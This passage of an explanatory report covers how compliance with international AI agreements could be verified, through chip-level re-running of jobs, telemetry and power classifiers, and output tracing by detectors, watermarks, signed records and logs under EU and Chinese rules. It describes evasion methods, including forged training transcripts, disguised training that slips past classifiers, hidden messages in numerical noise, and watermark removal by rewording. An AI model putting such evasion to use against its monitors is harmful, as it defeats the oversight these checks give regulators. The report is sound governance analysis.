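Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, examining about 770 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Strictly, this holds only if the run continues to twice the threshold, which gives chips time to save incriminating snapshots. For 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine 232,000 a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with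 the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The 10 million figure was a guess about the future in 2023. That many chips would equal 30 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimated that the world already had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025.

The weakest part is the transcript. Shavit adapted the re-running step from an earlier method called "proof-of-learning", and other researchers had already found ways to forge records that passed that method's checks. A government might also be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training cost. The hash logged in step 1 makes forgery harder, but it is unclear how to apply it to reinforcement learning, where a model produces much of its own data during training. Shavit left the problem of designing a provably secure version unsolved.

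### Re-running and rounding errors

Since 2023 researchers have made more progress on checking inference than on checking training. The main obstacle in both is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up huge quantities of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling at once.

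A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely words a language model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who repeats a chip's work on an ordinary processor cannot simply compare the outputs, because even honestly computed outputs may not match exactly.

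Karvonen and colleagues deal with the noise statistically. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company running the model and the verifier use the same seed, they should pick almost the same tokens, and in tests more than 98% matched. For each mismatch, the verifier calculates how close it came to picking the company's token. The gap is usually small if rounding caused the mismatch and larger if the company ran a different model. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

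Within 300 tokens, this method could tell almost perfectly whether a company had compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save money. It was less reliable at detecting a slight increase in randomness on one model, because the honest runs came from two kinds of chip and varied more. Customers have a reason to use such checks even without a treaty. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies offering the Kimi K2 model, where some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on one measure.

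Any tolerance for noise gives a cheat some room. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that an owner could use it to conceal messages or extra computation, and shows how to do without it. On Nvidia chips, inference gave identical results down to the last bit when Cankaya kept the following the same:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the work was divided among chips
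- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together at each step

Only the batch size changes often, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Cankaya found the exception in a few programs for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from real hardware. A verifier could therefore check work done on H100s without owning any. Because batch size affects the rounding, an exact comparison can also expose requests that the owner left out of the log. This does not always work, because batch size made no difference to the result when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

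Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 sequences of text a day gives a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand. This would take about 30 server processors, including the extra computation needed to imitate the rounding. The calculation treats the sequences as independent, but they come in 50 batches of 64. If the owner falsified whole batches, a sample of 50 would include a false one only about 5% of the time. Checking 3,200 batches would bring the chance back to 96% but take 64 times as much computation. By Cankaya's figures, that is still less than a thousandth of what OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, handles in a day.

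The prototype does not cover training, where the software adds numbers in an unpredictable order at more points. Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer fixed-order alternatives because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. If an agreement required them, verifiers could in principle reduce Shavit's ε to zero, which would leave much less room for forgery.

AI agents raise a different problem, because they look things up while they work and a website may have changed its answer by the time of the re-run. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes recording the original answer and supplying it to the agent during the re-run. The verifier can then check that the later steps follow from the recorded answer, but can't confirm that the website actually gave that answer.

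### Recognising training from measurements

Measuring a chip's power use or activity may be enough to tell training from inference and, unlike re-running a job, doesn't require the owner's code, data or weights.

Ansari reports 95% accuracy for recognising training in cooperative settings, but Ansari's source, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), describes the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. The data come from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), for which Tang, Chen and colleagues labelled 3,430 jobs on a single university cluster with older Nvidia V100 chips. Every job was AI training, and the task was to identify which kind of neural network was running. The result therefore shows that activity readings contain a lot of information, but not that anyone could use them to separate training from other work.

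Two experiments in 2026 tested that directly. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, taking nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs as training. On 10,000 chips doing only permitted work, that would mean around 300 false alarms in a single round of checks.

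They also spent five rounds trying to disguise training as something else. The classifier averaged 92% on kinds of disguise it had not seen before, but it scored below 90% on five of the 20 kinds and only 43% on the hardest. These results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That is probably a safe assumption when a cloud company checks its customers, but not when an inspector checks the cloud company, because the company controls the software that reports the readings.

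In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 with a probe clamped around its power cables, rather than relying on the chip's own readings. The probe sampled the current 10 million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not encountered before. Training stood out mainly because of the moment when the chip updates the model's weights, which never happens during inference.

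Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A cheat would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, which makes the work harder to fit into a compute budget. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one. They also used only one chip, and every recording of training included a complete weight update. A data centre would need thousands of probes, each protected from the owner.

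*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores another way to check chips without trusted readings. The verifier gives a chip demanding calculations and memory tasks, and infers from its response whether it is busy with something else. This could reveal that a chip its owner had declared idle was in use, but not necessarily what it was running.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would confirm that the chips were doing permitted work while recording their power use and network traffic, and would need to see the code again only if those measurements changed. The paper also suggests limiting what the chips can do by having inspectors group them into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones outside. Text answers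 would fit through the slow connections, but the constant exchange of updates in ordinary large-scale training would not. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. Advances in distributed training would weaken this limit.

### Six layers of evidence

No single method of checking what chips computed is reliable against a determined government, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining six in layers. The paper covers only uses of thousands of chips for months at a time. It argues that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own.

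| Layer | What it observes | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Traces of the code, data and models that the chip used | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and its resistance to tampering |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The taps, and that no traffic goes around them |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with declared jobs | The sensors, their sealed enclosures and the computers used to re-run jobs |
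| Whistleblowers | What staff know about violations | That enough people know, and that some will report it |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between the accounts of staff | That accomplices cannot lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Intercepted communications, informants and hacked systems | The agency that supplies the information |

The layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work. The technical layers could reveal much more, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a violator could get around them until researchers solve the open problems.

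They describe the layers as largely independent. If each of three layers misses a violation 20% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. Some failures would be related, though. Network taps and sensors both need a secure computer cluster to analyse what they collect, so a flaw in that cluster could disable both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the same employees.

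### Protecting secrets during a check

Developers will not hand their weights, code and training data to a rival government. Shavit's solution is a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together.

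Normally, the developer would give the verifier only hashes. For a check, the developer would load the real files into the neutral data centre. A program there would confirm that the files matched the hashes, repeat some of the computation and run whatever tests the agreement required. Only the results would leave the building. The verifier could also keep the content of its tests secret so that the developer could not prepare for them.

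Test results can still leak some information. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 125 bytes, far too little to steal a model that takes up terabytes. But that could be enough to reveal whether a rival had used a particular training method, so the parties would have to agree on which questions are allowed.

Trusting the neutral data centre's own hardware is harder. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so each side would have to accept some risk of a hidden back door. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both rivals trust "a tall order".

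Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, a partial alternative. The chip keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and signs a statement about the code that ran. Ansari considers this better suited to small checks on single chips than to frontier training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of them.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the inputs, would not need a trusted building. For large models, it still takes too much computation to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

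### What is ready and what needs years

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume a hard case, in which distributed training works well and militaries use the chips for secret work, so the task may be easier than they expect. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but think most of the methods they examined need years of development. Until then, they argue, access can often substitute for technology, because an inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a sophisticated sensor to find out what it does.

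Both reports favour adding equipment around existing chips over redesigning the chips. Harack and colleagues estimate that such equipment might take as little as several months to design, build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. One version of the equipment puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart give a longer estimate for this version, of under two years to design and test. The estimate of several months looks optimistic, since Harack and colleagues say that the cost and time needed to monitor networks on a large scale are unknown. Scher is an author of both reports, so they did not reach their general agreement independently.

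The ratings below compare Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 with Ansari's from April 2026.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High feasibility, under 1 year | Deployable now |
| Classifying jobs from measurements | High feasibility, under 2 years, if inspectors first see the code | Deployable now with a cooperative owner |
| Re-running recorded training | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years | Needs research and development |
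| Secure processor beside the chip | Medium feasibility, 2–5 years | Needs research and development |

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. These include counting operations inside the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, and building in an off-switch. The mechanisms that work today mostly help a government supervise companies on its own territory. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary features, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Work that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer depend on a few companies that governments can require to include them.

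Ansari's review came out before the prototypes by Cankaya, Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp. These prototypes strengthen the case for checking inference and classifying jobs, but none demonstrates a secure transcript of a large training run. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026, still describes indirect methods, such as power readings, as difficult to defend against deliberate evasion.

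### Chips outside the records

Re-running jobs can test whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete. If a company declares 10,000 chips and has another 2,000 in a building unknown to inspectors, the undeclared chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 150 days. Shavit accepts that if a company volunteered its transcripts, publishing them would not show that it had trained nothing else.

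*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats undeclared computing as a separate problem, covering both hidden sites and unexplained hours at known sites. Compute accounting can address the unexplained hours, but for hidden sites verifiers have to rely on the registry, the search for data centres and informants.

Shavit's scheme would also leave out some chips that inspectors know about. Firmware cannot easily distinguish training a model from running a climate simulation, and small research groups might find the logging too expensive. Older chips may lack the security features the scheme needs. Shavit would exempt some of these chips at first and press owners to enrol more over time, so the guarantee would cover only the chips an owner had agreed to have monitored.

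## Tracing model outputs

Even with a complete list of AI chips and a log of every job they ran, an inspector could not tell from reading a news article whether any of those chips had generated it. Investigators linked the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun to Syria's old stockpile through its impurities. A copied sentence carries no comparable trace of its origin, because the letters are the same whether they came from a person, a registered data centre or a laptop.

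Images are a little easier to trace than text. A 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million colour values, and a developer can mark the image by altering many of them too slightly for viewers to notice. A 200-word text has only about 270 tokens, all of them visible to readers.

Developers and regulators have four main ways of tracing an output. One is a log, which is the closest equivalent to a registry, and another is a signed record, which is a form of attestation.

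| Approach | What a checker looks for | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | Habits of style common in AI writing | It can accuse a human writer, who has no way to disprove the result |
| Watermark | A pattern in the word choices, found with a key | Short or heavily edited text contains too little of it |
| Signed provenance record | A signature in the file's metadata | It disappears when someone takes a screenshot or copies the text |
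| Output log | A near match among the provider's past outputs | It covers only what the provider generated and kept |

### Statistical detectors

A statistical detector needs no help from the company that made the model. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Others are classifiers trained on large samples of human and AI writing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions that such software can pick up habits such as AI models using the word "quietly" more than people expect.

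Early detectors of AI-generated text were poor. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested several of them, set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. OpenAI's classifier caught 30% of the passages written by GPT-3.5, and the commercial detector GPTZero caught 7%. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

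Newer detectors do much better. In a 2025 comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, the best detector, made by Pangram, had error rates close to zero. The newsletter service Substack has since built Pangram's detector into its site, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

But in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's guide to its marking rules, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) did not consider detectors of this kind mature enough to meet the legal standard. The two judgements conflict less than they appear to, because a comparison on a fixed set of passages cannot show how a detector will handle future models or people who try to fool it.

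Even a low error rate produces many false accusations if most writers are innocent. Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 500 of them. A detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will flag 475 AI essays and 95 human ones, so one accusation in six is false. An innocent student can't disprove the accusation, because the detector's score is the only evidence.

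Detection could also become harder as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that even the best possible detector is limited by how much AI writing differs from human writing:

A ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

Here A is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, and D is the difference between the two kinds of writing, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If D is 0.2, A cannot exceed 0.68. If D is 0, the detector does no better than chance. Krishna and colleagues cite a counterargument that the result does not hold in practice. One reason is that D grows with the length of the text, since small differences in word choice add up.

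### The word-list watermark

With a watermark, the developer deliberately makes the model's text differ from other text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known method. Before the model chooses each token, software seeds a random-number generator with the preceding few tokens and uses it to pick a list of favoured tokens from the vocabulary. The software then raises the odds of every token on that list. The list changes at each position, so no word is favoured throughout the text.

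A moderate watermark setting multiplies the odds of a favoured token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is favoured, its chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if the sentence has one right answer and a favoured alternative has a one in a thousand chance, the alternative's chance rises to only about seven in a thousand. The sentence will almost certainly stay correct, but it will contain almost no watermark.

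To check a text, a verifier rebuilds the list at each position and counts the favoured tokens. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, this does not require access to the model. The result is a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number from the favoured list, and γ is the share expected by chance. The top line is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom line is the typical size of a surplus that arises by luck.

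If half the vocabulary is favoured at each position (γ = 0.5), an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones. If 70% are favoured, the text has 140, and

z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

An unmarked text would score that high about once in 100 million tries. With 25 tokens and the same 70%, z is only 2.0, and about one unmarked text in 44 would score that high by chance. A teacher who checked 10,000 short answers written by students would wrongly flag more than 200.

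Editing the text lowers the score. If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens, about 70% of the untouched half and 50% of the new half will be on the list, or 60% overall. That reduces z to 2.8. The real score would probably be lower, because each new token also changes the list for the tokens after it. The checker would need about 800 tokens of the edited text to get back to 5.7.

These odds are accurate only if the formula fits real text. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors using this score raise more false alarms than the formula predicts. A provider therefore has to set its threshold by running the detector on a large amount of human writing.

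### SynthID and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the most widely used family of watermarks. Google said in May 2025 that SynthID had marked more than 10 billion items across images, audio, video and text. In the text version, the model draws several candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities, and the software picks between them using scores computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens, rather than a favoured list. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can tell afterwards where they came from.

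In a trial of the text watermark published in *Nature* in 2024, Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and others unmarked ones, about 20 million answers in all, and compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to Anthropic, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that the watermark does not bother users, but it does not show how often a detector finds the mark after people have edited and shared the text.

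Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now mark their text, including when customers reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic's announcement does not include an error rate for the detector, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much to trust a positive result.

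A positive result means only that Claude probably chose many of the words. If a journalist writes an article in German and Claude translates it, the translation will carry the mark because Claude chose every English word, even though a person did the reporting. Axios warned press offices that even tidying up a release with Claude could mark it, but Anthropic says light proofreading usually changes too few words to be detected. The mark doesn't identify the user or the conversation, which protects privacy but means the mark can't be used to find out who was responsible.

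A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so rewording the text can remove it, and no improvement in design will change that. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can survive every change that preserves a text's quality. Their proof relies on it being easier to judge a text than to write one. It does not show that removal is always easy or that most people will attempt it. A watermark can therefore identify much of the AI text that people pass on without trying to hide its source, but it is not reliable against someone determined to hide it.

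### Signed provenance records

A signed provenance record works like chip attestation, except that the provider's software signs a hash of the file and a statement that AI made the file. If someone alters a single pixel, the hash no longer matches.

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers also use it to record that a photograph came from a real camera. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that fits the EU code's description of signed metadata.

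A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark score, because forging one requires the provider's key. But the record is easy to lose. Anthropic warns that converting, re-saving or screenshotting a file can remove it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with its record intact to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. Plain text cannot carry a record, although a PDF or Word file can.

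A missing provenance record is much weaker evidence than a chip's failure to respond to a ping. Most images have never had a provenance record, so its absence does not distinguish a fake from an ordinary photograph. A record can also mislead, since a person's own drawing may have one just because Claude converted the file.

### The provider's log as a registry

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed that the provider store everything its model writes and search the collection for a near match to the text being checked, rather than look for a pattern in that text. Rewording changes a watermark but mostly preserves the meaning, so a search by meaning should still find the original.

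One version of the search converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the text in question and calculates

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. The score is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. The provider reports a match if the highest score in the collection passes a threshold. Krishna and colleagues also tried a simpler search based on shared words, called BM25, which worked better.

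The tests used collections of up to 15 million passages. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the search found 97.3% of reworded passages in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. Watermark detection did much worse on most of the heavily reworded text, falling from 100% to about 57% for one model. The search struggled with short texts, finding fewer than a quarter of reworded passages when they had only 20 tokens.

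False matches become more of a problem as the log grows. Thousands of people ask for an explanation of photosynthesis, so a student who writes a clear one unaided may well come close to something in the log. When the Wikipedia collection grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, the detection rate fell from 90% to 80.4%, because the threshold had to rise to keep false matches at 1%. A large provider might now generate 3 billion answers a day, 200 times the size of the test collection, and nobody has shown how the search performs at that scale.

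Repeated rewording can also defeat the search. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a test in which five rounds of rewriting cut detection by 75%. It was unclear whether the text still had the same meaning after those rounds, and if it did not, finding no match was arguably the correct result.

Storing a model's answers is the easiest of the practical problems, and would cost less than making them quick to search. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that logging ChatGPT would take 5 terabytes a month. Three billion answers a day, at 2,000 characters each, would take 6 terabytes a day, so one large hard disk could hold about five days of them.

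Privacy is a much harder problem, because the logged answers include medical advice, legal drafts and business plans, and a thief who copied the log would have them all. Even a search service that returns only yes or no can leak secrets. Someone who suspected a company of planning redundancies could submit a likely announcement and learn whether anyone had asked the model to write one. Providers could limit searches to approved organisations, but then a newspaper reader or an accused student would have to ask one of those organisations for help.

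A provider can instead keep a fingerprint of each output. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes a fingerprint as a condensed digital descriptor that can still match altered content. Fingerprints reduce what a thief could read, but someone could still test guesses about an output against them.

An inspector can compare a chip registry with the chips, but can't compare an output log with all the outputs, because they are scattered across the internet and most are gone. Only the provider knows whether it logged everything. A published hash of the log, like the one proposed for TSMC's records, would not reveal an answer that the provider never entered. A watermark could help, because if a long text carries the provider's mark but does not appear in the log, either the log is incomplete or the detector has made a mistake. However, the same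 company would normally run both the log and the detector.

A match in the log also does not prove that the model wrote the text. If a novelist asks a model to correct the spelling in a chapter, the log will contain the whole chapter. Dates can help settle such cases. A newspaper that published an article on Monday can show that it did not copy an answer the model gave on Tuesday. A watermark alone cannot show this, because it has no date.

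### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The code of practice sets out one voluntary way to comply. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Providers that sign must normally mark images, audio, video and documents with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and texts under 200 tokens need no mark.

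*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the 200-token limit with major providers. The limit also makes sense for detection, since the word-list test becomes convincing at about that length. But it exempts most social media posts and product reviews.

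Logging outputs is optional in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the first draft required it "where necessary". The final version says that a log alone is not sufficient. A provider that keeps a log may record only outputs, must delete them after use, and must give users control over what it logs. These rules are sensible protections for privacy, but they prevent an EU log from being a complete registry, because a person with something to hide can opt out.

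Providers must offer a free detector. They may restrict text-watermark detection to expert users, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, while its results remain less reliable. Anthropic has restricted its text detector this way, through a private preview, but anyone can check a file for its signed record.

Each provider's detector recognises only that provider's marks, so a fact-checker with an anonymous article may have to try many detectors. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, and their errors were independent, about 18% of human-written texts would be flagged by at least one. By 2 February 2027 providers must make it easier to find the right detector, for example by putting a publicly readable pointer to it in the content or by running a shared detection service.

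The providers' own tests are the main check on compliance. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so companies will use internal methods at first. National market surveillance authorities can ask for documents and for access to the marking and detection tools. Companies that have not signed the code must show that their own measures are adequate, and the Commission says different national authorities will assess those measures case by case.

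Besides reading the documents, an authority could test the provider's detector. An official could ask the provider's chatbot for 50 long essays, submit them to the detector and count how many it recognises. If it recognised all 50, the official could be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 6% of such essays. This would test the company's statement without a visit to a data centre. Checking for false alarms takes far more work. To confirm a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the official would need to submit about 300,000 human texts and get no false alarms.

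The Act also requires people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception is hard to check. Freshfields notes that publishers must name the responsible person and document their review process, but need not record each review. An inspector may therefore find no record of whether an editor read a given article.

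### What China requires

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. According to AGORA's summary, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), they require visible labels for users and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them, so a text can lose its hidden label when someone pastes it elsewhere.

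China compensates by also giving duties to users, app stores and platforms. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, and app stores must check an app's labelling materials before listing it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels. If they find no label but detect signs of AI, they mark the post as suspected AI content. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the rules also prohibit tampering with labels.

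If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. This makes the Chinese system better suited to finding the person responsible, but also more intrusive. Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, has described labelling as a way to establish who generated content and where it came from, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

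The regulator enforces the rules by investigating platforms. In February 2026 it published a group of cases about unlabelled AI content, and MLex's *China prepares to tighten oversight on AI-generated content labeling, official says* (2026) reported that an official had promised more inspections. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that in April regulators punished three more platforms, with measures including warnings and orders to fix the problem, and penalised the individuals responsible.

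These cases show that regulators are looking for violations, but not what share of AI content is labelled. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* argues that in practice regulators try to keep violations within a tolerable range and use recurring campaigns to deter the rest. This aim is modest but realistic, because nobody can count the unlabelled posts.

### Openly released weights

All of these duties depend on a company running the model. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, and the developer receives no copy of the output to log. Krishna and colleagues listed this limitation when they made their proposal.

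Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can leave out most watermarks. The weights only produce probabilities. Picking the tokens and adding the watermark both happen in separate software that the person controls. Researchers have trained models to produce a watermark through the weights themselves, but further training can weaken it. Signed records are also unreliable for locally run models, because a private key distributed with the model would no longer be private. The EU code accepts that some systems running locally cannot keep a signing key secure.

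The law covers only part of this gap. Article 50 applies to AI systems rather than models, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model must therefore mark the chatbot's text, even if it did not make the model. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines apply the article to open-source systems but distinguish them from open-source components such as models, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. The code encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, and for open-source releases it calls only for documentation that warns users against removing metadata marks.

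China's labeling rules have a similar limit. Caixin Global lists DeepSeek among the companies that have introduced labels, but DeepSeek also publishes its model weights. A person abroad can download them and generate text that never passes through DeepSeek's service or a Chinese platform.

For unmarked text from a downloaded model, a checker has only statistical detectors. These may correctly suggest that AI wrote the text, and sometimes which family of models it resembles. They cannot identify the computer that produced it or the person who requested it, and the developer has no record that could identify either.
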